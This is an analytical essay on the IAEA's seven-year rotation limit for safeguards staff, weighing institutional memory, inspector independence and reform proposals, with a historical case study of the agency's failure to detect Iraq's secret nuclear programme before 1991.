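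Findlay, an academic, spent two and a half years on his study and interviewed diplomats and officials, whom he does not name. David Waller, a former Deputy Director General for Management, reviewed the draft sections on management and finance. Waller's department had included human resources, so he was assessing criticism of a system he had helped to run. His review may have softened Findlay's verdict, although Findlay also reports the views of some harsh critics.

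Rockwood and colleagues wrote for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research institute. They held a two-day workshop for former safeguards staff and invited safeguards experts from governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. This group probably cared more about safeguards experience than about a developing country's chance to place a young engineer in Vienna. Goldschmidt, as head of Safeguards, had managed inspectors but did not have the final say on which of them stayed.

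These accounts include little from people who left when they reached the seven-year limit and went into other work, although those people could best describe the knowledge they took with them.

### Staff opposition and official support

Most of the staff who answered Zhang and Inomata's survey opposed the rotation policy or wanted it reformed. The reviewers do not separate these groups, and someone who wants clearer rules for extensions may be content with a limit. Only 37.2 per cent of staff responded, so a bare majority of respondents would be less than a fifth of the staff. People whose contracts were about to end had more reason than others to take part. Respondents came from the whole IAEA, so the result does not show the views of inspectors separately.

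The government representatives and IAEA officials whom Zhang and Inomata interviewed mostly wanted to keep the policy, though they thought the IAEA could apply it better. Four of the five governments named in the review belong to developing countries, which generally welcome the turnover. Findlay, however, writes that the rotation policy is often what aggravates Western governments most about IAEA management, and a former US State Department official told him that changing the seven-year limit would be the most important recommendation he could make. If Zhang and Inomata had met more of the large funders, they might well have found governments divided.

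The officials' support is harder to discount. Most of the senior managers interviewed in 2012 preferred to keep the policy, even though they have to cope with the disruption when experienced people leave. They also benefit from the policy, because they can let a contract expire instead of dismissing someone.

Staff and officials agreed more about how the IAEA chooses who may stay. The case of the two equally competent candidates came from Zhang and Inomata's interviews. Managers had recommended both for long-term appointments and the IAEA needed both, but one had to leave, and nobody gave convincing reasons for the choice.

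Zhang and Inomata recommended that the Director General apply the three criteria for long-term appointments strictly and consistently, and document each decision. That would not have saved the second person's job, because the obstacle was the informal 40 per cent guideline, which they did not recommend changing. With better records, she would at least have learned why she was not chosen, and any favouritism might have been exposed.

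Findlay recounts another case that critics often cite. Despite protests from the US government, the IAEA let go an experienced American technician whose skills it could not replace at its laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Findlay believes such mistakes are rare because a committee considers each case carefully. He may be right, but he gives no count, and outsiders are most likely to hear of a mistake when a government complains. An inspector from a country with a small mission in Vienna might leave just as large a gap without anyone outside her section noticing.

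### Departures without a handover

Zhang and Inomata also heard about key staff who left without preparing information or documents for their colleagues and successors. This hurt the work of their divisions and departments, in some cases severely. The IAEA lost institutional memory, and sometimes its reputation with partners suffered.

The review does not state how many such cases there were, whether any occurred in Safeguards, or why the people left. Some may have reached the seven-year limit, but others may have retired or resigned, and someone who leaves no notes after 27 years probably does more damage than someone who leaves none after seven. These cases are stronger evidence of poor handovers than of harm from the limit. The two problems are still connected, because an organisation that replaces people often has a greater need for good handovers.

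The IAEA was already trying to improve its knowledge management. In 2011 it set up a steering group with members from different departments, and between May and August 2012 it adopted a policy, guidelines and a plan. Each department described its main working processes so that the group could look for weak points. The group also worked on induction packages for new staff and handover procedures for departing staff, and its chair was to report to the Director General every year.

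Zhang and Inomata reviewed these measures within months of their adoption and called them a work in progress. Most of the failed handovers they heard about must have happened under the earlier arrangements, so those failures are weak evidence of whether the new policy worked. They asked the Director General to examine how staff were putting the policy into practice. They also wanted the IAEA to ensure that every departing employee briefs either a successor or the remaining staff on the main issues of the post and tells them where to find the necessary information.

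In such a briefing, an inspector can list the open questions about a facility and say where the relevant files are, but it is harder to write down which of the operator's explanations have proved reliable or what a normal delay at the plant looks like. She also cannot leave a full account of her cases for the whole section, because confidentiality rules limit who may read it. Rockwood and colleagues note that only certain people in the Department of Safeguards may see sensitive information from inspections and reports, and only when they need to know it.

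Having successors arrive before inspectors leave would help. According to Findlay, the Commission of Eminent Persons, a high-level advisory group, found in 2008 that replacements often arrived months after posts became vacant. In those cases the departing inspector can only brief a colleague, who must later brief the successor from memory. At the recent starting pay of about 8,500 dollars a month, a one-month overlap for each of 20 departures would cost about 170,000 dollars a year. The IAEA would need that money on top of the ordinary budget for the posts, because it would pay two people for one job during each overlap.

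A known end date helps managers recruit early. It also makes a handover easier to schedule, but only if the IAEA decides on extensions in good time. An inspector who spends her last months still hoping for a long-term appointment has little reason to start writing up her files.

### Memory, recruitment and training

The strongest criticism of the limit concerns institutional memory. The IAEA long exempted inspectors to protect it, and Zhang and Inomata, drawing partly on a paper by the Secretariat, list possible harm to it among the policy's drawbacks. Defenders can answer that the Director General may keep people in essential functions past the limit, and that former staff remain part of a friendly network. The exceptions are the better answer, because former staff can explain how a measuring device used to perform, but the IAEA can hardly discuss a current inspection with someone who now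 works for a government.

The evidence on recruitment is weaker. Zhang and Inomata write that the lack of job security may put off qualified people, especially in certain age groups, and that those who join may face hardship if they cannot find suitable work afterwards. Findlay adds that industry and national regulators can offer better pay. A 42-year-old engineer with children at school has good reason to refuse a job that may end when she is 49, though a younger specialist whose employer will hold her post open might find the same contract attractive. These reviewers do not report how many people declined an offer because of the limit, which would be better evidence of its effect than the number of applications.

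Some warnings about recruitment concern retirements that would have happened with or without the limit. Findlay reports that in 2005 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, described "a looming human capital crisis" at the IAEA because many inspectors and managers were due to retire within five years. By the end of 2009, according to an IAEA director whom Findlay cites, 22 per cent of inspectors were still approaching retirement. Goldschmidt wrote of an emerging staffing crisis in 2010 and blamed the contract system and the salary structure.

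Rockwood and colleagues think the number of people with operating experience in the nuclear industry is shrinking, so in the longer term the IAEA may find it harder to replace the staff it sends away. This weakens one of the main arguments for the limit, because turnover brings in current technical knowledge only if people with that knowledge are available and want to join.

More turnover also means more training, and Zhang and Inomata thought the IAEA was spending too little on it. The IAEA was setting aside 0.38 per cent of its regular budget, and they recommended about 1 per cent, the usual level in the UN system. The increase would have been about 1.9 million euros a year on the 2010 budget. They argued for it partly because of the number of recruits they expected by 2018. Defenders of the limit who count the savings from lower starting salaries should also accept the cost of the extra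 training.

A trained replacement may still be unable to start work, because an inspector can work in a state only after it has accepted her designation, and she may also need a visa. Rockwood and colleagues report that in 2017 the IAEA had visa problems in 10 per cent of the states with safeguards agreements in force, and that in roughly a quarter of states it had few designated inspectors or none. They do not blame the rotation policy for this. But whenever an inspector leaves, her successor needs these approvals from each state where she will work, which gives an uncooperative government another chance to delay.

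### Whether inspectors remain independent

Some critics fear that inspectors who expect to return to a national employer will avoid offending their own government. Suppose an inspector on leave from a state laboratory has two years left in Vienna and finds an inconsistency in the records of a country with which her government is negotiating a reactor sale. Even without a threat, she might feel pressure not to report it, because she knows her government will decide on her next job. Rockwood and colleagues write that a strict rotation policy can hamper the department's efforts to keep inspectors independent of national interests.

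Their discussion of the policy includes no example of an inspector who softened a finding for this reason. Such cases would be hard to detect, so the lack of examples is only weak reassurance. Inspectors usually work with colleagues of other nationalities, which makes it harder for one person to suppress a measurement but does less to prevent someone from avoiding an awkward question.

Defenders of the limit see the movement of staff between Vienna and national institutions as a benefit. Findlay quotes Maurice Strong, a Canadian who held senior UN posts, as saying that it makes "nationally sensitive people out of international public servants". Strong meant this as praise, and such sensitivity is probably useful in technical cooperation, but it is one of the things critics fear in an inspector.

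Turnover also gives governments more opportunities to interfere in appointments, because they can lobby each time a post falls vacant after seven years. Senior managers told Findlay that they spend a great deal of time dealing with diplomatic missions that want the IAEA to hire their nationals. Long-term appointments do not entirely remove this pressure, because they come up for renewal every five years and the Director General, who decides, depends on the support of member states.

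In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), Tariq Rauf described political pressure on the agency but did not mention staff contracts. Rauf, who once headed the IAEA's office for verification and security policy coordination, said the pressure came from the governments that fund and direct the IAEA, above all the United States, which pays about 25 per cent of the regular budget. He also said that some states give the IAEA intelligence about another country but forbid it to share this with the accused government. The IAEA cannot independently verify such information, and Rauf thinks its growing use has made safeguards more political.

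Rauf was not asked about the seven-year limit, and he sits on the advisory board of the Russian think tank that published the interview. His account still suggests that independence depends heavily on things longer contracts would not change. An inspector with a permanent contract would receive the same intelligence under the same conditions, and the Board considering her findings would be just as divided.

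### Retiring in place

The best argument against giving most inspectors long careers is that some would stay in their posts but stop making an effort, which Rockwood and colleagues call "retiring in place". Even competent long-serving staff can block a younger colleague's promotion or keep the IAEA from hiring outsiders at senior levels. A junior inspector who sees no vacancy above her for the next 15 years may resign, and the IAEA loses the experience that the longer contracts were supposed to preserve.

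The obvious alternative to a general time limit is to extend good performers' contracts and let the others go. This works only if managers record poor performance as well as good. Rockwood and colleagues write that, by most accounts, this is not the prevailing culture at the IAEA. The rotation policy allows a supervisor to avoid the unpleasant conversation, and perhaps the appeal, that would follow a bad report on a weak inspector.

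The limit therefore makes up for weak management and may also help to sustain it. Managers already had some means of dismissing poor performers, since the IAEA's auditor, whom Findlay quotes, urged "more active use of the tools available" to do so. The problem extended to the IAEA's executive managers, for whom Zhang and Inomata had to recommend a formal system of performance assessment in 2012. Staff who answered their survey wanted managers to have more management training.

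Ending the limit without changing these habits could leave Safeguards with more veterans, both excellent and poor. But the limit is a crude remedy, because it removes excellent and poor inspectors alike after seven years unless the Director General intervenes. Until then, a poor inspector may keep her job because nobody wants to act.

### The specialities that take longest to learn

Rockwood and colleagues suggest that the IAEA might relax the limit for environmental sampling analysts and material balance analysts, as well as for inspectors. They do not say how many years either kind of analyst needs to become competent.

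The work plausibly requires a long apprenticeship. Plants typically take a full physical inventory of their nuclear material about once a year, so a material balance analyst who leaves after seven years will have seen about seven closed balances for a given plant, the first few as a beginner. If the plant's figures tend to drift in one direction, she may not begin to recognise the pattern until around her fourth or fifth year. An environmental sampling analyst has to judge whether a few particles on a wipe fit what a state has said about a building's past, and experience of similar buildings helps.

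Longer service brings a proportionally larger gain in jobs that take longer to learn. If an analyst needs four years to become competent, the IAEA gets three fully productive years from her under a seven-year limit and ten, more than three times as many, if she stays for 14. For a specialist who needs only one year, the number rises from six to 13, which is little more than double. The four-year figure is only an illustration, and the IAEA would need real figures for each kind of post before it could base limits on learning time. It could estimate them from its own records, for example from when supervisors first let analysts sign off evaluations alone.

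### Open-ended contracts with compensation

Goldschmidt made the most radical reform proposal in 2010, suggesting that the IAEA offer each new recruit a choice between the existing fixed-term system and a contract like those in the private sector. The second contract would have no end date after a one-year probation period. The IAEA could terminate it at any time with a defined period of notice and compensation based on length of service. Good specialists could then stay without waiting for a single decision around their seventh year, and managers could dismiss weak ones earlier.

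The compensation would influence how often managers used that power. If it were one month's pay for each year of service, replacing a weak inspector after ten years would cost the IAEA ten months' pay, plus roughly ten and a half months of lost output while her successor learned the job, on the earlier estimate. If she did 60 per cent of the normal work, keeping her would lose the IAEA almost five months of output a year, so it would recover the cost of replacing her in a little over four years. Dismissal would make financial sense if she were 45, but probably not if she were 59.

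Compensation might also make supervisors more willing to dismiss a colleague, because the colleague would leave with money. Supervisors would still need evidence, since a dismissed inspector could complain to the ILO Tribunal.

The proposal could also make inspectors more vulnerable to political pressure. A government angry about a finding has little influence over an inspector until her fixed-term contract comes up for extension. If the Director General could give her notice in any month, the government could press for her removal immediately. The IAEA could reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for dismissal or sending each case to an independent panel, but either safeguard would also slow the dismissal of inspectors who perform poorly.

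Member states might also object that an open-ended contract is a permanent appointment under another name. If most recruits chose one, the IAEA would struggle to claim it was keeping its permanent staff to a minimum, as the Statute requires. Goldschmidt expected the biggest obstacle to improving safeguards to be an almost universal resistance to change, and thought reform would need the full support of both the Director General and member states.

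### Different limits for different posts

Rockwood and colleagues proposed more modest changes in 2019. They recommended that the IAEA identify the posts that require specialised training and institutional memory, and let staff who continue to perform well stay in them longer. The criteria for extensions should be clear to staff. The Director General could do much of this under the existing continuity test. If the IAEA published a list of such posts, applicants for analyst jobs would know before moving to Vienna that a long career was possible.

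The 40 per cent guideline would soon limit this reform. In November 2011, on Zhang and Inomata's figures, the departments other than Safeguards had about 127 long-term staff among 494 professionals. If they kept that number, a 40 per cent ceiling for the whole IAEA would allow 238 long-term staff in Safeguards, or 57 per cent of the department, which already had about 226. The Director General could therefore have added only a dozen there without taking long-term appointments from other departments or exceeding the guideline. Giving everyone in Safeguards a long-term appointment would have raised the share for the whole IAEA to about 60 per cent.

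Rockwood and colleagues also suggest moving people between posts inside the IAEA instead of ending their employment. An inspector might spend six years on one group of states and then move to another group, or to training. She would keep her general skill in verification, and her former colleagues could still consult her about old cases. Her successor, new to the facilities she had left, might notice assumptions she had stopped questioning. In 2012 the IAEA already had a programme of temporary reassignments and also supported longer ones. However, internal moves do not bring in anyone from outside, so they do not help keep the agency's technical knowledge current.

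The proposed remedy for outdated technical knowledge is a voluntary or compulsory sabbatical. Inspectors would work temporarily in a national nuclear facility and then return to the IAEA, which would make formal arrangements with facilities willing to host them. For example, an inspector trained on water-cooled reactors could spend a year with engineers developing a molten salt reactor. This answers the argument for fresh knowledge more directly than replacing her with a newcomer who has no inspection experience.

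The IAEA would have to cover for staff on leave. If its 226 long-term safeguards staff had each spent one year in seven away, about 32 would have been absent at any time. At the average professional pay of 2010, substitutes would have cost about 2.7 million euros a year, or about 2 per cent of the 128.7 million euros that Findlay gives for the nuclear verification budget. The host organisation could pay the inspector's salary instead, but she would then be taking money from an organisation that the IAEA might have to inspect. At the least, she should not work on the host's country for some time after her return.

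Rockwood and colleagues also suggest that member states train candidates before they join, so that inspectors become useful sooner, and that the IAEA formally study its staffing practices, including the effect of sudden safeguards tasks that draw people away from other divisions. Early training would reduce the harm done by the seven-year limit without changing it. Its main drawback is that wealthy states can more easily afford such programmes; the United States already had one in 2012. Unless states opened the courses to foreigners, nationals of wealthy states could gain an advantage over applicants from the developing countries that the IAEA is trying to recruit from.

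### Keeping the limit but managing it better

Findlay concluded in 2012 that the rotation policy on balance served the IAEA well, and recommended keeping it while dealing with its side effects. He said the agency should plan for successions, recruit more quickly and strengthen its procedures so that it does not lose essential people by mistake. He wanted the Director General to have more freedom to use money and other incentives to attract and keep critical staff. He also proposed raising the mandatory retirement age from 62 to 65, which would have kept the most experienced inspectors for up to three more years.

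His judgement reflects the needs of the whole IAEA, most of whose professionals work outside Safeguards, and one could accept it and still treat inspectors differently. His proposals also leave out the hardest choice, which is whether to allow more long-term appointments. As long as their number is capped, a better procedure can change who leaves but can hardly keep more people. The IAEA's auditor addressed this by recommending a long-term share above 40 per cent and a more balanced mix of contracts in every department.

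Findlay reports similar advice from the Commission of Eminent Persons, which proposed letting the Director General offer higher salaries or career employment to people the IAEA could not do without. The Commission also encouraged governments to train experts for work in Vienna. Findlay adds that governments could offer nationals who go there bonuses or promotion on their return. Such rewards would make a seven-year tour more attractive, but they would also give inspectors another reason to stay on good terms with their governments.

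### Linking staffing changes to a larger budget

Noah Mayhew, one of Rockwood's co-authors, later wrote about the subject again with Ian Stewart in *The Nonproliferation Review*. According to VCDNP's *Meeting the Growing Safeguards Burden*, they saw three ways for the IAEA to cope with a growing workload on a nearly static budget: budget growth tied to changes in staffing policies, further development of safeguards methods, and new technology. They expected all three to meet political resistance and recommended more intensive dialogue among member states while that resistance lasted.

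Linking a budget increase to staff retention makes political sense. Western governments, which provide much of the budget, dislike losing experienced inspectors and might agree to pay more if the IAEA promised to keep them. Keeping them would leave fewer vacancies, so developing countries would probably want something in return, such as more money for technical cooperation or training places for their nationals.

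By the earlier estimates, keeping an experienced inspector costs the IAEA about as much as employing a series of newcomers, so the agency can do it without a larger budget. It would need more money for the reforms that come with longer careers, such as cover for sabbaticals, higher salaries for scarce specialists and overlaps between departing staff and their successors.

IAEA policy bars the use of voluntary contributions for inspectors' salaries, according to a GAO study reported in the trade newsletter WTTL, so governments that want better retention cannot simply pay inspectors themselves. Findlay mentions short contracts funded by a home government as a way of staying on, but the policy appears to rule these out for inspectors. Rockwood and colleagues explain that inspections must be funded from the regular budget to remain neutral. The restriction keeps inspectors from depending on a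 single government for their pay, but it also means that any plan to spend more on them needs the agreement of member states that disagree about the seven-year limit itself.

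## The failure to detect Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for about a decade before the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors visited the country regularly during those years and did not detect it. Inspectors were then exempt in practice from the seven-year limit, so the case is not evidence that the limit caused the failure. It is better evidence of how an inspectorate can forget part of its job when nothing forces its staff to leave, and of the expertise it needs once it starts looking for secret nuclear work.

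### What Iraq declared and what it hid

Under its 1972 safeguards agreement with the IAEA, Iraq declared two research reactors, a fuel fabrication plant and a separate store, according to a later written answer to the UK Parliament by the British Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd. All four facilities were at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors went there twice a year, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), and the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

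The IAEA was surprised by what it found when it gained access to the rest of Tuwaitha after the war. *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002), a Washington Institute policy brief by Chen Zak, quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the first postwar inspection, describing a whole new research and development area where safeguards inspectors had never been. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there, on the same site as the buildings that inspectors visited every six months.

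Zak puts the programme's cost at 10 to 15 billion dollars and its workforce at about 20,000, and says the IAEA eventually found nuclear activities at thirty sites. Iraq produced uranium at a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, near the Syrian border. It built a plant at Tarmiya for calutrons, which use very large magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a weapon, and planned a duplicate in the north. Other groups worked on gas centrifuges, which separate the same kind of uranium by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and on the explosive parts of a bomb.

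Iraq also planned to use material it had declared. It later told the IAEA that it had meant to extract the enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and convert it into metal by April 1991, but that coalition air raids stopped the work in January. Because the fuel was under safeguards, ordinary accounting might have exposed the attempt, but inspectors came only about every six months, and Iraq could have begun just after a visit.

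UN Security Council Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, gave inspectors access to any site, person or document in Iraq. The IAEA formed a small Action Team, reporting to the Director General, to lead the nuclear inspections. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) records that Iraq's declaration of 27 April listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant at Al Qaim but left out Tarmiya and its weapon development sites.

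The first inspectors arrived in mid-May and found wrecked buildings that Iraq had stripped of equipment. The second team spent most of its inspection looking for the calutron magnets. When guards at a military camp refused to let the inspectors in, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Colleagues caught up with it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents in Baghdad describing work on the weapon itself.

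### Limits on access and information

Iraq's safeguards agreement followed a model for states that had renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1997) explains that the model limited routine access to agreed strategic points within a plant, allowed fewer inspections than earlier agreements and specified inspectors' tasks in detail. On a routine visit, an inspector at a Tuwaitha reactor could count the fuel but could not go to an undeclared building and ask what was inside.

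The IAEA could also request a special inspection if it lacked the information to judge whether a state was complying. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Robert Kelley (2023) writes that the IAEA has effectively forfeited this right by not using it. He notes two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, both after the discoveries in Iraq. Kelley had worked within the system as a deputy leader of the Action Team.

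There had been grounds for suspicion. Findlay, writing in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit (2022), mentions press reports of nuclear smuggling by Iraq, unexplained events at its facilities and Saddam Hussein's public statements of his nuclear ambitions. Israel had bombed one of the Tuwaitha reactors in 1981 because it suspected a weapons programme. But inspectors were not allowed to use press reports in judging compliance and had to rely on the state's declarations and their own visits. Governments were also reluctant to share intelligence that might reveal how they had obtained it. Kelley says that when the United States bombed the Al Qaim plant in January 1991, it knew the plant was producing uranium, but the IAEA did not.

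Sharing intelligence might not have been enough to expose the whole programme. In the IAEA Bulletin (1994) Bruno Pellaud, then head of the Department of Safeguards, wrote that Iraq's effort became known only after the war, which overturned the belief that national intelligence agencies would reveal a hidden programme. Kelley, by contrast, writes that Western agencies had followed Iraq's centrifuge purchases for years and that the European press often discussed them. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the programme, since Thorne writes that information about the calutrons surfaced only after the first post-war inspection. With better intelligence, the IAEA might have learned of the centrifuges and Al Qaim in the 1980s but still missed the calutrons at Tarmiya.

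Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, says in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that he believes inspectors could have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if they had had the legal powers the IAEA gained later. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to doubt that staffing decided the outcome, since experienced inspectors had no more right than new ones to enter those buildings. However, the legal limits do not explain why the IAEA never tried a special inspection before 1991.

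### What member states wanted

The failure stemmed partly from the negotiation of the model agreement. A committee of member states worked on the text for 11 months and discussed whether inspections should also aim to detect undeclared facilities. Rudolf Rometsch, who headed the Department of Safeguards from 1969 to 1978, recalled in a panel discussion published in the IAEA Bulletin (1994) that the committee clearly concluded that "looking for clandestine activities was out of the question". The IAEA designed its inspections accordingly.

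During the negotiations, the states rejected a South African proposal to restrict safeguards to declared material. Findlay says in *Pursuit* that they rejected it because a state intent on cheating could leave material off its declaration. The states agreed to a text that covered all of a country's nuclear material, but to inspections that checked only what it had declared.

Rometsch was speaking 24 years later, after Iraq had embarrassed the department he once ran, and he had a motive for attributing the decision to governments. But his successor, Hans Grümm, who headed Safeguards from 1978 to 1983, remembered similar resistance. He told the same panel that in 1979 the department tried to discuss whether states' initial declarations were complete, and that several states objected. He got the terms "undeclared facility" and "undeclared material" into the IAEA's 1980 safeguards glossary only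 by bypassing those states.

States also insisted on equal treatment. The system Rometsch described made the inspection effort in a country nearly proportional to the size of its nuclear activity, which in practice meant its declared activity. Grümm complained that this concentrated inspectors in open democracies, where he thought the press would have reported any diversion before the inspectors arrived. Under this system, Iraq's two research reactors warranted two visits a year, even though the country's dictator spoke of nuclear weapons.

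### How the IAEA chose and trained its inspectors

Findlay (2021), in *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture*, reports that member states in effect nominated the inspectors. The IAEA had no rigorous selection process and did not choose people for their skill at investigation. In the early years it gave them little training, and their reports to headquarters were unsystematic and badly filed, so a new inspector might never have found a predecessor's note about an unexplained building.

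These weaknesses probably mattered less by the late 1980s. Grümm said that during his tenure the department created a training section and computerised its inspection reports. Findlay writes in *Pursuit* that the IAEA neither encouraged nor trained inspectors to look for signs of undeclared work. Better training in measuring fuel would therefore have improved their existing work without helping much to detect Iraq's programme.

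Computerised reports may have had a similar drawback. Peter Tempus, who succeeded Grümm, recalled that inspectors did not welcome computers because they feared a fixed scheme would keep them from doing what they thought necessary at a facility. A standard form makes a fuel count easy to retrieve, but it may have no place to record that a neighbouring building has an unusually large power supply.

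State nomination had a longer-lasting effect because it influenced the beliefs recruits brought with them. Governments that did not want inspectors to search for hidden facilities supplied the inspectors, mostly from their own nuclear establishments. Even if those governments chose candidates in good faith, an engineer who had spent ten years keeping a plant's material accounts would naturally see safeguards as accounting.

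### A mistaken assumption and how it spread

By the 1980s many people at the IAEA believed that safeguards concerned only declared material. Laura Rockwood, later lead author of *IAEA Safeguards*, joined in 1985, about 15 years after the model agreement was negotiated and five years after Grümm's additions to the glossary. She told Findlay that she was surprised at how common the belief was, even in the Office of Legal Affairs, whose job was to interpret such texts. Colleagues also thought the IAEA could not use special inspections to clarify suspected undeclared activities.

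Findlay treats the belief that only declared material mattered as part of the IAEA's *safeguards culture*, the shared assumptions and habits that shape how safeguards staff work. He borrows a scheme from the organisational theorist Edgar Schein, who distinguished an organisation's visible products, the values it professes and its underlying assumptions. At the IAEA, the agreements are visible products and the claim to serve international peace is a professed value. The belief about declared material was an underlying assumption, and nobody had to defend it because hardly anyone stated it.

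He suggests several reasons why it took hold. As memory of the negotiations faded, new staff assumed their task was to detect the diversion of declared material. The word "diversion" encouraged the idea, since it suggests moving something away from a known place, whereas a state that secretly mines and enriches its own uranium diverts nothing. Inspectors with an engineering background preferred measuring material to speculating about what might be missing. The amount of declared material grew faster than the budget, and no major violation came to light to shake confidence.

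Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, gave an example of how experienced people passed the assumption on. After a week-long meeting of the IAEA's safeguards advisory group, he told his boss that he did not understand why safeguards covered only declared material, because nobody would divert material they had declared. Howsley was right, but experience had made his boss confident of the opposite. His boss replied, with what Howsley remembered as an air of superiority, that he would eventually understand.

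The IAEA later lost track of where the assumption had come from. In 1993 Rich Hooper, who was leading the agency's work on reforms, tried to find out why safeguards had come to focus on declared material. He spent a couple of weeks with David Fischer, a former senior IAEA official who had witnessed much of the history, and concluded that there was no answer. Yet Rometsch still remembered a decision, which he described a year later. Either Hooper had not heard of it or he did not think it explained enough.

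Findlay (2022) examines the question at book length in *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*. At the book's launch, according to VCDNP (2023), he discussed political and institutional explanations alongside the cultural one and said that an organisation's values, norms and perceptions are difficult to analyse. In the 2021 paper he calls the drift towards declared material "over-determined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. It is therefore hard to say how much the culture contributed, since states' resistance and the limits on access might have produced the same result without it. Culture best explains what the other causes leave open, which is how an organisation that gave up a power because states objected could then forget that it had the power. That would be strange unless people had stopped discussing it.

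### Whether a different staffing policy would have helped

Inspectors could stay as long as the IAEA wanted to keep them, but knowledge of what the agreements allowed faded within 15 years. Someone who was 35 during the negotiations would have been only 50 when Rockwood arrived. Long service may help preserve such knowledge, but it does not guarantee it.

The safeguards department already had many newcomers in the early 1980s, which weakens an argument that defenders of the limit could make, that the IAEA needed more of them to challenge long-serving staff. Grümm said he had persuaded the Board to increase the department's staff from 200 to 400 within five years. At least half the staff at the end of that period therefore had less than five years' service. By the method used earlier for staff still learning the job, the share in 2011 would have been about a third (0.46 × 5/7). The department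 that missed Iraq's programme thus had a larger share of newcomers then than the department that critics now worry is losing experience, yet the assumption was still widespread when Rockwood joined soon afterwards.

Growth differs somewhat from turnover, because the older staff stayed to teach the recruits. By the time Iraq's programme was well under way, a strict seven-year limit would have removed everyone who had joined in the early 1970s. But each group of recruits would still have learned the job, and the assumption with it, from people who had joined a few years earlier.

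Rockwood and Howsley show that newcomers ask good questions, but veterans sometimes do too. The writer in the *IAEA Bulletin* of 1997 had already mocked the preoccupation with material unaccounted for (MUF) as "mufomania" in the 1970s. More turnover would have brought in more people like Howsley, but it would have helped only if someone in authority had taken their questions seriously. It might have helped more if the recruits had come from different backgrounds, such as customs investigation or intelligence analysis, where people expect to be deceived.

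The events of 1991 are also evidence against blaming the failure on a stale workforce. Perricos came from the Department of Safeguards, and Thorne, who led the fifth inspection, had been one of its senior staff. People trained under the old system helped to uncover the programme within months once they could enter any building and had intelligence to guide them. Thorne writes that the IAEA inspectors had an advantage over the UN teams searching for missiles and chemical weapons because the IAEA inspectors had already worked together in an established organisation. The first nuclear inspection began less than six weeks after the Security Council's resolution, while the UN teams took longer to train and organise. Thorne was praising his own colleagues, but the comparison is reasonable because all the teams received their task from the same resolution.

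### The specialists the IAEA had to borrow

Experienced inspectors could not do everything that the Action Team needed. The first inspection team had 35 members, partly from the Department of Safeguards and partly experts from governments. The outsiders knew about enrichment and weapons technology, unexploded bombs and the safety of damaged buildings. Later teams needed other skills:

| Task | Who did it |
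|---|---|
| Tracing the centrifuge programme | Specialists from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States |
| Choosing which documents to seize in Baghdad | Arabic linguists, many of them American |
| Checking whether a dam near Mosul hid a nuclear site | An engineer from the US Bureau of Reclamation |
| Searching the Tigris for cooling-water intakes of a rumoured reactor | French military divers |

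Kelley writes that the IAEA had no centrifuge expertise on its staff in 1991. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands could supply it because they jointly owned Urenco, a company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. Their specialists went to Iraq looking for the serial numbers of machines they knew Iraq had bought.

This supports the case for recruiting people with current technical knowledge, since nobody could have learned centrifuge design by inspecting Iraq's declared reactors for 20 years. But recognising the calutrons required older knowledge. American scientists had used them in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the United States later abandoned the method. At Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory, the first team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large but could not say what the plant was for. Its purpose became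 much clearer after experts who had worked on the American calutrons studied the team's photographs. A recruit straight from a modern enrichment plant would probably not have recognised what the veterans of a 46-year-old project did. Thorne warns against dismissing the method as obsolete, because computers and the magnets developed for particle accelerators had made it more promising.

The inspections were also a small enough job that borrowing specialists made sense. Kelley estimates that they took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, or roughly 600 a year. A speaker on another 1994 panel in the *IAEA Bulletin* put the IAEA's inspections worldwide at 11,000 person-days a year. It would make little sense to keep a dam engineer or a team of divers on the permanent staff for a question that came up once.

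Governments that lent experts to the IAEA also gained influence over the inspections. Virtually all the American inspectors came from intelligence units of the US Department of Energy. Kelley, an American who was himself on loan, says they pursued their work aggressively and often independently of the IAEA's own group, and that the strong American influence on the early inspections annoyed the Action Team. Unlike IAEA staff inspectors, who may worry about finding their next job at home, these inspectors already had jobs there.

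Expertise in weapon design was a special case because the IAEA had few weapons experts to retain, so longer contracts would not have filled the gap. Nuclear-armed states keep this knowledge secret, and only a few people with security clearance may study another country's designs. When the IAEA examined South Africa's abandoned weapons programme in 1993, it again brought in weapons experts from outside.

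### The reforms and the skills they required

The changes to safeguards after 1991 dealt mainly with access and information. In 1993 the Board asked the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards for ways to tighten verification. The work became known as Programme 93+2 because its deadline was an NPT conference two years later, according to the Acronym Institute. Wedekind and Larrimore report in *IAEA symposium on international safeguards* that the programme aimed to improve the detection of undeclared facilities and activities and to make conventional safeguards more cost-effective.

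In March 1995 the Board divided the proposals into two parts. One contained measures that the IAEA already had legal authority to use but had not been using. Under the old practice, for example, a state did not have to report a new facility until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Zak explains that the new rule requires a report 180 days before construction begins. The IAEA could have sought several of these measures in the 1980s if its staff had remembered their authority and states had been willing to accept the measures.

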